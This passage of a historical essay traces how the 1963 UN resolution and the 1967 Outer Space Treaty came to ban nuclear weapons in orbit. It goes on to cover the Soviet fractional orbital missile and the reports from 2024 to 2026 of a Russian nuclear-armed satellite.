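| 1958 | 20 | Inspections only with what amounted to a Soviet veto |
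| Late 1961 | 20 | None; each side should rely on its own instruments |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | No more than 3 |
| July 1963 | None, if the treaty left out underground tests | None |

A misunderstanding made the gap harder to close. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept what he took to be an American offer of two to four inspections a year. Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, insisted that he had suggested eight to ten, only two of which had to be in areas without earthquakes. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Dean had spoken with the Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. Dean's aide confirmed his figures, but Soviet negotiators continued to cite the lower ones.

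Washington and Moscow disagreed more deeply about the purpose of inspections than about their number. The gap between three inspections and seven looked small enough for a compromise, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. But some of the American pressure for inspection came from a hope, which Eisenhower shared, that it would open up Soviet society to outside observers. Khrushchev objected to it for much the same reason, and told the British ambassador that the Western scientists who favoured inspection wanted to introduce spies. When the final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, he withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections.

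The negotiators then set underground tests aside and agreed within ten days to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side was confident its own instruments would detect an explosion. The United States dropped a clause that would have allowed peaceful nuclear explosions, and in return the Soviet Union accepted a right to withdraw. The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. The Joint Chiefs supported it on condition that the United States kept testing underground and improved its monitoring. Underground tests became routine, and both superpowers used them to develop new weapons.

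The test ban left out underground tests, which neither side could reliably detect on its own. The two governments agreed to keep bombs out of orbit even though neither could tell a bomb from any other satellite, probably because cheating in orbit would gain a country much less than cheating underground. A hidden underground test could help to perfect a new warhead, while American analysts thought that one bomb on a satellite had negligible military value. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, made a related argument for the test ban, that the United States would run a greater risk without it than with it. A government weighs the risks of a treaty against the risks of having none, and it needs less certainty that it can detect cheating when a rival has less to gain from it.

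### Gromyko's offer

Partly because of the Cuban missile crisis, the State Department revived the orbital ban in a paper on what to negotiate with Moscow after Cuba. On 21 June 1963 Mexico proposed a draft treaty against nuclear weapons in space, which the United States neither supported nor opposed. In July Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy to the test ban talks, to find out whether the Soviet Union would agree not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. Khrushchev then agreed with Rusk in Moscow that such an arrangement would be useful, according to ACDA's history.

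By then Moscow had dropped its demand about foreign bases, at least for this purpose, and had stopped pressing for a ban on spy satellites. Khrushchev told the Belgian statesman Paul-Henri Spaak that both sides could now photograph each other from space. Buono attributes the change mainly to the Soviet Union's own reconnaissance programme, which was becoming useful. He adds that Soviet leaders were slowly realising secrecy could hurt them, because the Americans tended to overestimate forces they could not see. The evidence for Soviet motives comes largely from American notes of conversations, so they are less certain than American motives.

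In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usachev, told Garthoff privately that his government had been "very wary" of a demand for inspection. Fisher's approach eleven months earlier had evidently not settled this last worry. Garthoff answered that the United States would not insist on inspection. On 19 September Gromyko told the UN General Assembly that his government was ready to ban nuclear weapons from space "here and now".

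Porteous gives Garthoff's personal initiative much of the credit. Garthoff's reply probably removed the last serious doubt, but Khrushchev had already accepted the principle. Other private conversations may have helped. According to a record released by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), a Soviet official named Stashevski told an American acquaintance that he had reported one of their talks about nuclear weapons in space to senior levels in Moscow, and that he believed the talk had contributed to the agreement. He had an obvious reason to think his own conversation important, and the evidence for Garthoff's exchange is stronger because Gromyko spoke so soon after it.

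### The meeting of 8 October

The two governments now agreed on the substance but not on the form. Gromyko wanted something as close to a formal agreement as possible, and the Soviet Union had drafted a joint declaration. Rusk told him the draft looked too formal. On 8 October Rusk met the Committee of Principals, the senior American officials who dealt with arms control, to decide what to offer instead. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* records their arguments in detail.

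A treaty would have needed the consent of the Senate, which had approved the test ban by 80 votes to 19 only two weeks before. William Foster, the director of ACDA, had heard concern in Congress that the administration was rushing. Rusk also objected on diplomatic grounds that if the United States made one small agreement after another with Moscow while Berlin, Laos and Vietnam remained unsettled, it might create an "illusion of progress" or seem blind to the bigger problems. Under Secretary George Ball joined the meeting after speaking to Kennedy and reported that the president was dubious about anything that resembled an executive agreement, a pact that a president makes without the Senate's consent. Kennedy thought a General Assembly resolution would avoid trouble with Congress, and he asked whether the United States could control the text.

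So the American side wanted the weaker commitment, which does not mean it took the ban less seriously. A resolution needed no Senate vote, and a government that accepted one could change course more easily, which mattered to officials who had just given up inspection.

#### Which weapons?

The Joint Chiefs preferred the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" to "nuclear weapons" because, as their representative General Hamlett explained, they had hoped it would leave room for small nuclear weapons in orbit. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had first assumed that they chose the broader-sounding phrase to cover biological and chemical weapons too. Wiesner understood that the small nuclear weapons were meant for missile defence, while the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting describes them as anti-satellite weapons. Hamlett also worried that a ban on "nuclear weapons" might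 cause confusion about nuclear-powered rockets. The only doubtful case was Orion, a design for a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions, and Fisher pointed out that the test ban already prohibited it.

Paul Nitze, speaking for the Defense Department, saw no reason for the United States to restrict itself on smaller weapons, but he admitted that no one had a clear idea why they needed the loophole. Wiesner replied that no definition could separate twenty small warheads aimed at a city from one large one. Rusk settled the matter by saying that if anyone asked whether the phrase covered all nuclear weapons and the United States said anything but "yes", then "we had better not go into the arrangement at all". Hamlett agreed.

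Wiesner had another argument against the loophole. The arrangement rested on the expectation that only a few objects would be in orbit, and he said the appearance of 100 to 500 would be "a reason to worry". If the agreement allowed large numbers of nuclear-armed defence satellites, a high count would no longer be a warning sign, and the agreement had no other check. Although counting satellites could not expose a single hidden bomb, it could give warning of a force large enough to matter, since the American estimate of that year put a useful Soviet force at 80 to 200 satellites.

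Porteous quotes Wiesner's figure to support inspection today, when more than 48,600 objects are tracked in space. Wiesner was arguing about a loophole, not predicting commercial satellites. His reasoning still supports Porteous, because a hundred unexplained satellites would have stood out in 1963 but would not be noticed by number alone now.

#### A way out

Because the arrangement included no inspection, several officials wanted a way to leave it. Foster asked for a chance to review it and withdraw, though he expected the Soviet Union to prefer something more permanent. Nitze doubted that a mere statement of intentions needed a termination clause. Fisher answered that it was desirable to have something in the public record.

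Rusk first thought of borrowing the test ban treaty's withdrawal clause, which let a party leave if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests. Dobrynin had indicated that Moscow might accept something similar. But Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, warned that if the declaration looked too much like the treaty, the administration would find it hard to explain why it did not want a treaty. Rusk also questioned a draft that mentioned "technological advance" as a reason to withdraw, because it seemed to imply that the United States would put a weapon in orbit as soon as it had developed one. He suggested instead that the United States promise to inform the General Assembly if extraordinary events changed its view.

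According to the State Department's *Record of Committee of Principals meeting, October 8*, the officials decided that the American speech, rather than the resolution, would include language letting the United States reopen the question of verification later and withdraw if necessary. The resolution's text would have to suit both governments, and both would reject any amendment that either disliked. The two governments would show each other their statements in advance but would not make them identical, so that Congress would not see a disguised agreement. The United States would accept the words "nuclear weapons" if the Soviet Union preferred them.

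Nitze suggested telling Congress that the resolution created no obligation. Rusk objected that the Soviet Union would use the same argument. He said a resolution was a resolution "and nothing more", but "We were starting at the bottom of the ladder of 'obligations'", and they would see how far up they went. He wanted the commitment to be loose enough for Congress to accept but strong enough for Moscow to take seriously.

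Near the end of the meeting, the CIA's representative, Marengo, asked whether the Soviet Union would agree not to debate other uses of space. Rusk thought it would, because the Soviet Union appeared to be "tacitly accepting" reconnaissance and seemed to be conducting it too. Marengo replied that this had been the CIA's only problem. Buono calls this tacit consent the biggest prize for the United States. It was also the least secure part of the bargain, because nobody wrote it down. It probably lasted because each government now had satellites that it wanted the other to leave alone.

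### Resolution 1884

Kennedy told reporters on 9 October that there was "no agreement" to ban nuclear weapons from space, but that American and Soviet views coincided. He met Gromyko the next day to settle how to proceed. The Soviet Union had made an exception for orbit without changing its general policy, and when Rusk and Gromyko discussed disarmament that same day, they disagreed as much as before. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 10, between Rusk and Gromyko*, Rusk compared disarmament to an infantry advance, in which some troops deal with a pocket of resistance while the rest keep advancing. Gromyko answered that individual steps had to belong to a complete programme, so that everybody would know what came next, and he brought up American bases again.

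Mexico's ambassador, Luis Padilla Nervo, presented the resolution, and the General Assembly adopted it by acclamation, without a counted vote, on 17 October 1963. Its official title is the UN General Assembly's *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963), after the very subject from which its supporters had worked to separate it. It has two operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly welcomes the stated intention of the Soviet Union and the United States not to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in outer space. In the second, it "solemnly calls upon all States" to do three things:

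- to refrain from placing objects that carry such weapons in orbit around the Earth;
- to refrain from installing the weapons on celestial bodies or stationing them in space in any other way;
- to refrain from causing or encouraging anyone else to do so, or taking part.

The Assembly welcomed the two governments' stated intention not to station such weapons in space and, in a separate paragraph, called on all states to refrain from putting them in orbit. Porteous writes that the resolution committed the two governments, and quotes a promise not to station such weapons in space "or place in orbit" any objects carrying them, which combines the two paragraphs. The resolution was not binding, set up no inspections or penalties, and did not define "weapons of mass destruction". It also did not forbid a state to design or build an orbital weapon and keep it on the ground. American officials later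 expected Moscow to use this argument for its orbital rockets, according to a document released by the NRO.

This was in substance a bargain between Washington and Moscow, which controlled the wording and could block any amendment. Rusk told his colleagues that if the Americans wanted Mexico to put the text forward and the Soviets wanted the Czechs, everyone would know who was behind it. Other countries still had some influence. Green's proposal had forced Washington to consider a separate ban, and by October American officials expected Mexico and Canada to introduce a resolution whether the superpowers did or not. The two governments agreed on a text partly to keep control of that debate.

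A United Nations resolution allowed Kennedy to make the commitment without Senate approval and let the two governments ask every other state to make the same promise. The UN could not force either government to keep that promise. When American officials later suggested that Moscow publicly reaffirm the resolution, the Soviet ambassador assured them that his government strictly observed it and would continue to do so. According to the NRO record, he added the condition that other states do the same.

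## How did the 1963 promise become the Outer Space Treaty?

In 1963 Gromyko wanted a formal agreement on weapons in orbit, while Rusk preferred a UN resolution. Less than three years later the United States asked for a treaty, mainly because of the Moon. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, told the General Assembly in December 1965 that states would need a treaty on the Moon within a few years. In February 1966 the Soviet probe Luna 9 made the first soft landing there. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, State Department officials worried that people might reach the Moon before a binding rule barred their governments from claiming territory there.

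The General Assembly had already rejected national claims to territory in space, in 1961 and again in its Declaration of Legal Principles in December 1963, but neither resolution was legally binding. Neither superpower could be sure of landing on the Moon first, so both had a reason to rule out claims in advance. Secretary of State Dean Rusk also wanted a quick agreement to show that the superpowers could cooperate despite the war in Vietnam. Soviet motives are less well documented, but the Soviet Union soon tried to use the treaty to obtain tracking stations abroad.

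### Two drafts

President Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May 1966, and the United States and the Soviet Union both submitted drafts on 16 June. The negotiations took place in the Legal Subcommittee of the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which had 28 member states and was chaired by the Polish jurist Manfred Lachs. The subcommittee met in Geneva from 12 July to 4 August and in New York from 12 to 16 September.

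*The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (Dembling and Arons, 1967) follows the talks article by article. Dembling and Arons were NASA lawyers, and Dembling was also a member of the American delegation. Their account tends to favour the American reading of disputed clauses. Goldberg later recalled that the two sides had agreed on 80 per cent of the text before the talks began. The table shows the main differences.

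| Question | American position | Soviet position | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The Moon and other celestial bodies | All of outer space | All of outer space |
| Visits to stations on the Moon | Open at all times | Open on a basis of reciprocity, at an agreed time | Open on a basis of reciprocity, after reasonable notice |
| Reports on space activities | Compulsory | Voluntary | Required as far as "feasible and practicable" |
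| Tracking stations abroad | For each host country to decide | A host to one space power must offer the same to others | Hosts must consider requests equally but can refuse |
| Disputes | International Court of Justice | Consultation | No provision |
| Who may join | UN members and certain others | All states | All states |

India, Austria, Japan, France and Mexico all sided with the Soviet Union on the treaty's scope, because several articles would have been hard to apply on the Moon without also applying them in the space around it. The Americans gave way on this first, and in return the Soviet delegation agreed to consider American clauses on reporting and access.

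The treaty covers bombs in orbit because the American delegation accepted the Soviet wording of the ban. Johnson's outline in May had banned weapons of mass destruction only on celestial bodies. *The Province of All Mankind* describes both drafts as banning nuclear weapons throughout space, which is hard to reconcile with an American draft limited to celestial bodies. The United States gave up little by accepting the Soviet wording, since it had already promised as much in 1963.

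The Soviet delegation wanted to prohibit military equipment on the Moon, arguing that allowing it would create a loophole. The Americans answered that the rockets carrying astronauts had come out of military research. The final treaty allowed military equipment for peaceful purposes, and the United States accepted a Soviet request to add "installations" to the list of forbidden military structures.

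### The quarrel over tracking stations

A dispute over tracking stations nearly ended the talks. A ground station can follow a satellite only while the satellite is above the horizon, so a space programme needs stations around the world. The United States had agreements with several countries that hosted its stations, and the Soviet Union wanted a comparable network. Platon Morozov, the chief Soviet delegate, explained that a state could refuse all such requests, but if it let one country build a station on its territory, it would have to give other countries the same opportunity.

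The American delegation objected that this would penalise cooperation. A country that had helped one space power would have to give the same help to every later one, whatever it had received in return the first time, while a country that used its stations only for its own programme would owe nothing. Twelve other delegations agreed, including Australia, Brazil, Japan and Mexico, which already had tracking agreements with the United States. Morozov offered to pay the hosts' expenses but kept the demand, and the Soviet delegation refused to settle the remaining articles until the subcommittee resolved this one.

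The New York session ended without agreement. On 22 September Rusk told Soviet diplomats that if they insisted on equal access, the two superpowers might be the only countries to sign. *Widening the horizons of outer space law* (Masson-Zwaan, 2023) recounts that the United States also offered to discuss Soviet tracking from American territory. On 4 October the Soviet Union submitted a revised draft that accepted a compromise. Under the final text, a host country must consider requests "on a basis of equality", but no station can be built without its agreement.

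The Soviet Union probably dropped its demand for equal access to tracking stations because almost nobody outside its own bloc supported it. *The Province of All Mankind* instead presents this as a trade, in which the United States accepted reciprocity and advance notice for visits on the Moon. But Dembling and Arons report that the Americans had offered both before the New York session ended.

On 30 November, Goldberg reported to the State Department that the subcommittee was still working on some legal questions, including the definition of outer space, which the treaty does not provide. Johnson announced agreement on 8 December, and the General Assembly endorsed the text unanimously on 19 December.

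### What the smaller states obtained

Masson-Zwaan gives Lachs much of the credit for the agreement, although negotiators settled the hardest question outside his subcommittee. Countries that hosted tracking stations had a more visible effect, because the Soviet proposal would have imposed obligations mainly on them.

Developing countries also changed the text. In the Soviet draft, the principle that exploring and using space should benefit all peoples, whatever their level of development, appeared only in the preamble. Brazil and others got it moved into Article I, making it part of the binding commitment. Egypt, then officially the United Arab Republic, contributed the provision that the UN Secretary-General should pass on the information that governments report, but failed to get a requirement that space powers provide facilities to other countries.

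Smaller states had less success in broadening the treaty's military limits. India called it "disastrous" that the ban did not extend to conventional weapons. Delegates from Iran, Japan, Brazil and Mexico asked why only celestial bodies, and not the space around them, were reserved for peaceful purposes. Morozov replied that the question would have to wait until after the treaty. The superpowers already had military satellites in orbit and did not intend to give them up.

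### What states gave up

Article II bars states from claiming outer space, the Moon or other celestial bodies, whether by sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. The delegates debated it for only a few minutes. States had long acquired land on Earth by discovering and occupying it, so the concession was large on paper, but in 1966 no state had any territory in space to lose. The article left the ownership of minerals unclear. Most delegations agreed with France that the freedom to "use" space included exploiting it, for example by mining the Moon, and both superpowers later defended a right to exploit its resources.

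Article IV contains the ban on bombs in orbit. States undertake not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space. On the Moon and other celestial bodies, it also forbids military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres. It leaves a great deal legal:

- missiles that carry nuclear warheads through space on their way to a target;
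- conventional weapons in orbit;
- anti-satellite weapons, as long as they do not put a nuclear weapon in orbit;
- satellites for spying, military communications and targeting;
- orbital bombs that a state builds but keeps on the ground.

Within months, governments had to decide whether the ban covered a Soviet warhead that came down before completing an orbit.

Articles VI and VII make governments answer for private operators. During negotiations over the 1963 declaration, the United States wanted to allow private activity in space and the Soviet Union opposed it. Article VI allows companies to operate in space, but their government must authorise and continually supervise them. Dembling and Arons concluded that the article requires at least a licensing system with enforceable rules. The government also bears international responsibility for what the companies do, so it cannot escape the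 treaty by leaving a forbidden activity to one of them.

Article VII makes a state liable for damage caused by objects that it launches or pays someone else to launch. India wanted this to mean liability even without fault, but other delegations preferred to leave the details to a separate treaty. The Liability Convention of 1971 adopted India's principle for damage on the ground and to aircraft in flight. For damage in space, the injured party has to show fault.

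Under Article IX, a state that plans a potentially harmful experiment in space must first consult the countries it might affect. Other states can request consultations if they hear of the plan, but none of these countries can stop the experiment. Japan proposed that states also notify the Secretary-General in advance. Morozov, the Soviet delegate, refused because the Soviet Union did not want the Secretary-General to have any role in applying the treaty.

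Article XII opens stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visitors from other parties. It does not apply in orbit, where a hidden bomb would have mattered most. India suggested extending the article to outer space, since states might one day build platforms there, but the other delegations do not seem to have taken the idea seriously.

Even on the Moon, the right to visit is uncertain. Several delegations feared that the word "reciprocity" would let a government close its own stations by never asking to see anyone else's. The United States accepted the word on the understanding that a state could refuse a visit only to a country that had itself refused one. Goldberg also said that the duty to give notice of a visit did not give the host a veto. Neither interpretation appears in the treaty.

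Article XVI lets any party leave a year after giving written notice, provided the treaty has been in force for at least a year. Unlike the withdrawal clause of the test ban treaty, it does not require a reason.

### No secretariat, court or inspectorate

There had been more ambitious proposals. In 1959, a UN committee suggested that states might adopt some form of international administration for celestial bodies. The American space lawyer Andrew Haley went much further and proposed a sovereign authority from which every country would need a licence to launch or even own a spacecraft. Like the Baruch Plan, his scheme would have put a whole technology under one body.

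The treaty created no new body. The American draft would have sent disputes to the International Court of Justice, but neither side pressed the matter, because earlier talks had shown that they would not agree. Parties to a dispute therefore have to find a method they both accept. The United States had also wanted states to deposit their ratifications with the UN Secretary-General, but the Soviet Union argued that he would then have to ask the General Assembly which states could join. The treaty was meant to be open to all states, and China and East Germany were outside the UN, so states deposited their ratifications with the American, British and Soviet governments instead.

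States therefore gave up some freedom of action throughout outer space, but very little secrecy. They kept the right to leave the treaty and the final say on whether someone had broken its rules. Amendments bind only the states that accept them.

### The Antarctic model

Much of this structure came from the Antarctic Treaty, which twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed in December 1959. It reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes, forbids military bases and weapons tests, and allows soldiers and military equipment to support research. The Outer Space Treaty has similar rules for the Moon. Its reporting clause also borrows the Antarctic Treaty's wording "feasible and practicable", which made the duty to report loose enough for the Soviet Union to accept.

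The Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty differ on territory. Seven countries had already claimed parts of Antarctica, so the Antarctic Treaty bars new claims without requiring anyone to renounce an old one. No country had claimed territory in space, so negotiators could ban all claims there.

The Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty also differ on inspection. In Antarctica, all areas and stations are "open at all times to inspection" by observers the parties choose. The first American draft for the Moon copied this rule, and Goldberg told the subcommittee that it had caused no difficulties in Antarctica. He later told the Senate that an unexpected visit on the Moon could endanger astronauts with limited oxygen. That is a reasonable argument for requiring notice, but it does not explain why the treaty has no inspection in orbit.

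Under the Antarctic Treaty, the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors on a continent where it had little to hide, three years before it resisted them at home in the test ban talks. The parties inspect each other using their own inspectors, without a global authority. Orbit was a harder case because both the United States and the Soviet Union had secret satellites there.

### The Senate hearings of 1967

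At Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearings in March and April 1967, senators asked whether the United States could inspect other countries' satellites for nuclear weapons, and the administration said no. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had opposed a declaration without inspection in 1962, but their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, now supported the treaty on the understanding that the military would keep preparing for a violation. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, he said that the United States would need more satellite reconnaissance to check Soviet compliance, and more research on anti-satellite weapons to counter the conventional weapons that remained legal.

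Cyrus Vance, the deputy secretary of defense, admitted that the Soviet Union could put a small number of nuclear weapons in orbit without being detected, but argued that so few would not be a significant threat. American intelligence analysts had taken a similar view in 1963. Buono also cites America's Vela satellites as a sign that detection was improving, but they were designed to detect nuclear explosions and could not have found an unexploded bomb in orbit.

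Some senators were unconvinced. Strom Thurmond said the treaty was "nothing more than a scrap of paper" to the Soviet Union. J. William Fulbright and Albert Gore worried that Article I might oblige the United States to share its communications satellites. The committee recorded its understanding that the country could still decide how to share the benefits of its space programme.

The Senate consented to the treaty on 25 April by 88 votes to 0. The treaty did not interfere with any weapon the United States planned to deploy, and the military had endorsed it. Buono adds that no senator wanted to be seen voting against a ban on nuclear weapons in space. Newspapers, including the Chicago Tribune, had already remarked on how little the two governments were giving up.

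Sixty states signed the treaty on 27 January 1967, the day it opened for signature, and it entered into force on 10 October. Thirty years later it had 92 parties, according to *Negotiating Issues in Forming the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space* (Dembling, 1997). The Secure World Foundation (2025), a space policy organization, counts 116. The total may have changed slightly since, because the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States* lists a change to the parties in January 2026.

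## Has the ban held, and was it the agreement that held it?

There is no public evidence that any state has put a nuclear weapon in orbit. In February 1967, American officials preparing for questions from Congress were confident that they could detect any launch. But according to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, they admitted that a disguised weapon might be impossible to identify. A large force would have been much harder to hide, so the record is good evidence that nobody stationed many bombs in orbit, but weaker evidence that nobody put up even one.

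Two weapons have tested the limits of the ban. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union deployed a missile that would have carried its warhead most of the way around the world on an orbital path. Since 2024 the United States has said that Russia is developing a nuclear-armed satellite.

### The Soviet orbital missile

In March 1962 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet missiles could fly the long way round the Earth and arrive from directions where the United States had no warning radars, and that "global missiles cannot be spotted in time." The Federation of American Scientists treats this speech as the first hint of the fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS). Several Soviet design bureaus competed to build it, and the government chose Mikhail Yangel's R-36O, a version of a large intercontinental missile. The R-36O first flew in 1965.

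The R-36O would have sent its warhead south into a low orbit across Antarctica, out of view of the American radars, instead of in a high arc over the Arctic. It would then have slowed the warhead so that it fell on its target before completing an orbit.

The low path also shortened the warning time. Because the Earth is curved, a radar can detect an object at an altitude of 1,000 km from about 3,400 km away, but one at 150 km from only about 1,400 km away. An object at orbital speed covers that shorter distance in about three minutes.

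The Soviet Union gave up accuracy to achieve this surprise. According to Air Power Australia, the missile carried a single warhead, and half the warheads would land more than 1,100 metres from the target. In *Taking LEO Off the Board*, a study of Russian thinking about war in space, Stein (2026) judges that the missile was too inaccurate to threaten America's ability to retaliate.

Accounts of when the missile entered service range from 1967 to 1969. Stein puts its deployment in 1967 but also writes that the Soviet Union declared it operational after its twentieth launch, in 1968. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War* dates the first unit's activation to 25 August 1969. The later dates are more convincing because they refer to specific events. The Soviet Union built 18 silos for the missile near its launch site at Baikonur.

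### Why Washington did not call it a violation

Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, announced the Soviet tests on 3 November 1967, less than a month after the Outer Space Treaty took effect. He argued that they did not violate it, for three reasons:

- the test missiles had carried no nuclear warhead;
- the test vehicles had come down before completing an orbit;
- the treaty did not prohibit developing a weapon.

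McNamara had not warned the State Department, where officials argued internally that the treaty was not limited to full orbits. Some members of Congress considered the tests a violation, and allied governments complained in private. American intelligence agencies suggested that the missile might be a step towards a weapon that would stay up for many orbits.

The administration overruled the State Department, which then went further than McNamara and told American diplomats at NATO that even a test with a live warhead would not have violated the treaty, because it was aimed at weapons that stayed in orbit more permanently.

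McNamara's first and third reasons are sound, but the second is doubtful. Article IV forbids states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit and sets no minimum number of circuits. An object moving fast enough to stay up is in orbit even if it brakes after half a circuit. But the dispute mattered little in practice, because the Soviet Union had no reason to fly an armed R-36O except in a nuclear war. In peacetime it tested the missile without a warhead and kept it in silos, both of which the treaty allowed.

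The administration also had diplomatic reasons to be lenient. The Space Review argues that the administration needed Soviet help to finish the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which mattered far more. Stein thinks Washington wanted to protect the Outer Space Treaty and could ignore the weapon because it was so inaccurate. Both explanations are plausible and compatible.

SALT II, an arms treaty that Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, forbade the United States and the Soviet Union to develop, test or deploy systems for putting nuclear weapons into orbit, and it explicitly included fractional orbital missiles. The Soviet Union was to dismantle 12 of its 18 launchers for these missiles and could convert the other six for missile tests. The US Senate never approved SALT II, so it never became legally binding, but both governments said they would respect it.

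Air Power Australia reports that the missiles stayed in their silos until 1983 and credits SALT II with their removal. By then the Soviet Union was giving up much less, because the United States had built new radars in California and Massachusetts, and Soviet missiles with several warheads each were a better use of a large rocket.

The START treaty of 1991 repeated the ban on fractional orbital missiles, but it expired in 2009 and its successor left the ban out. No treaty in force forbids states from building these missiles. Stein writes that China has tested an orbital bombardment system and that Russia's new Sarmat missile, which Russia tested in May 2026, is meant to fly the southern route again.

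### The nuclear-armed satellite

The American allegation against Russia became public after Mike Turner, the chairman of the House intelligence committee, asked President Biden on 14 February 2024 to declassify information about a serious threat to national security. The White House said that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon, that it was not yet an active threat, and that deploying it would violate the Outer Space Treaty. President Putin denied that Russia intended to put nuclear weapons in space. A month after Turner's request, *Russia Working on New Space-Based Anti-Satellite Capabilities* (2024), from the Polish research institute PISM, noted that the disclosures did not explain how the system would work, or even whether it had a nuclear warhead or only nuclear propulsion.

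American officials linked the programme to Cosmos 2553, a satellite Russia launched in February 2022, a few weeks before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It orbits about 2,000 km up, in a region of strong radiation. The Russian defence ministry said the satellite was testing how instruments withstand radiation and charged particles. InternetUA's *«Фізику не підробиш»* (2026) quotes Mallory Stewart, a State Department official, as replying that no other spacecraft used that region. She also said its radiation was too weak for the accelerated tests Russia described.

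Nobody has publicly shown that the Russian satellite Cosmos 2553 carries a nuclear explosive. SWP (2025), a German foreign policy institute, describes a consensus that it is not a live weapon, though American media have cited officials who say it carries a dummy warhead. The satellite has probably stopped working. NV's *Secret Russian satellite for nuclear arms likely defunct* (2025) reports that the tracking company LeoLabs saw it tumbling on radar and said in December 2024 that it had high confidence in that finding.

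#### The veto of 24 April 2024

The United States and Japan took the matter to the UN Security Council with a draft resolution that had more than 60 co-sponsors. On 24 April 2024, thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it.

Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador, asked why a government that was following the rules would refuse to reaffirm them. But Russia had another reason to vote no. According to *Russia Vetoes U.N. Security Council Resolution on Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2024), Russia and China had first proposed an amendment endorsing their own draft treaty against all weapons in space. The amendment failed, with seven votes for, seven against and one abstention. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation thinks Russia wanted to force the United States either to veto its own resolution or to endorse a treaty it disliked. Russia could then cite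 the amendment's failure as its reason for the veto.

The draft also called on states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit, whereas the Outer Space Treaty forbids only placing them there. A government designing such a weapon but with no plans to launch it would have had a reason to reject the draft. The veto is therefore some evidence that Russia is developing such a weapon, and weaker evidence that it intends to put one in orbit.

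#### The reports of 2025 and 2026

American officials repeated the warning after the administration changed in 2025. *Defense Intelligence Agency assesses Russia’s counterspace developments* (Defence Industry Europe) summarises the agency's threat assessment from that year, which described a Russian satellite meant to carry a nuclear device. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) still described the weapon as not ready for deployment. *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026) quotes the agency's October 2026 warning that such a weapon could disable or damage thousands of satellites.

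On 23 November 2026, the German broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that Western intelligence services believed Russia had built a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S several years earlier and stored it near Moscow. According to warnings from early November, Russia could launch the satellite within 60 days, and it would be ready for use soon afterwards.

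In *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, the arms control scholar Lewis (2026) examined how the reporters worded these claims. In some passages they wrote that Russia "could" launch the satellite, and in others that it apparently planned to or that Western services assumed it intended to. Lewis could not tell how likely the intelligence analysts thought a launch was. The reporters also did not make clear whether they had read the warnings or only heard about them.

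German officials neither confirmed nor denied the story, but a government spokesman told reporters that Berlin took it very seriously (Cook, 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*). Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said the claims were hardly worth taking seriously. The Russian embassy in Berlin called them part of a propaganda campaign (The Moscow Times, 2026, *Kremlin Dismisses Reports About Alleged Nuclear-Armed Satellite Launch*). Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, said he did not think there was evidence of Russia putting anything nuclear in orbit (Cole, 2026, *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*).

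On 1 December NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called the reports deeply worrying. In the remarks quoted in Jyllands-Posten's *Nato er dybt bekymret for russisk atomvåben i rummet* (2026), he described a violation that would occur if Russia placed the weapon in orbit, not one that had already happened.

American officials of both parties have stood by the allegation for almost three years, so Russia probably has a development programme. It is much less certain that Russia has finished a weapon and decided to launch it, because outsiders cannot check the intelligence behind the public case.

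### What the treaty forbids

According to Porteous, the United States alleges that a nuclear anti-satellite weapon is being developed in violation of the treaty, but development alone does not violate it. The table lists the steps separately.

| Step | Does Article IV forbid it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and building an orbital nuclear weapon on the ground | No | Sputnik-S, if the German reports are right |
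| Launching a satellite to test parts of the weapon, without a nuclear explosive | No | Cosmos 2553, by the American account |
| Launching a nuclear weapon into orbit | Yes, once it is in orbit | None known |
| Stationing a nuclear weapon in space | Yes, even if nobody ever uses it | None known |

The gap between the second and third steps could be very short. If the German reports are accurate, Russia could comply with the treaty until the day of the launch and have a usable weapon in orbit soon afterwards. Other governments would see the launch but would have to rely on intelligence to know what was on board.

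The treaty also allows conventional weapons in orbit, and the United States now says it has some. TechSpot's *The US just admitted, for the first time, that it has weapons* (2026) reports that the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said in September 2026 that the country had deployed weapons in orbit to defend against hostile action. Aviation Week's *U.S. Puts Its Orbital Weapons On The Record* (2026) describes them as co-orbital weapons, which attack a satellite from an orbit of their own. So the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has apparently held, but it has not kept other weapons out of space.

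### Did the governments give up anything they wanted?

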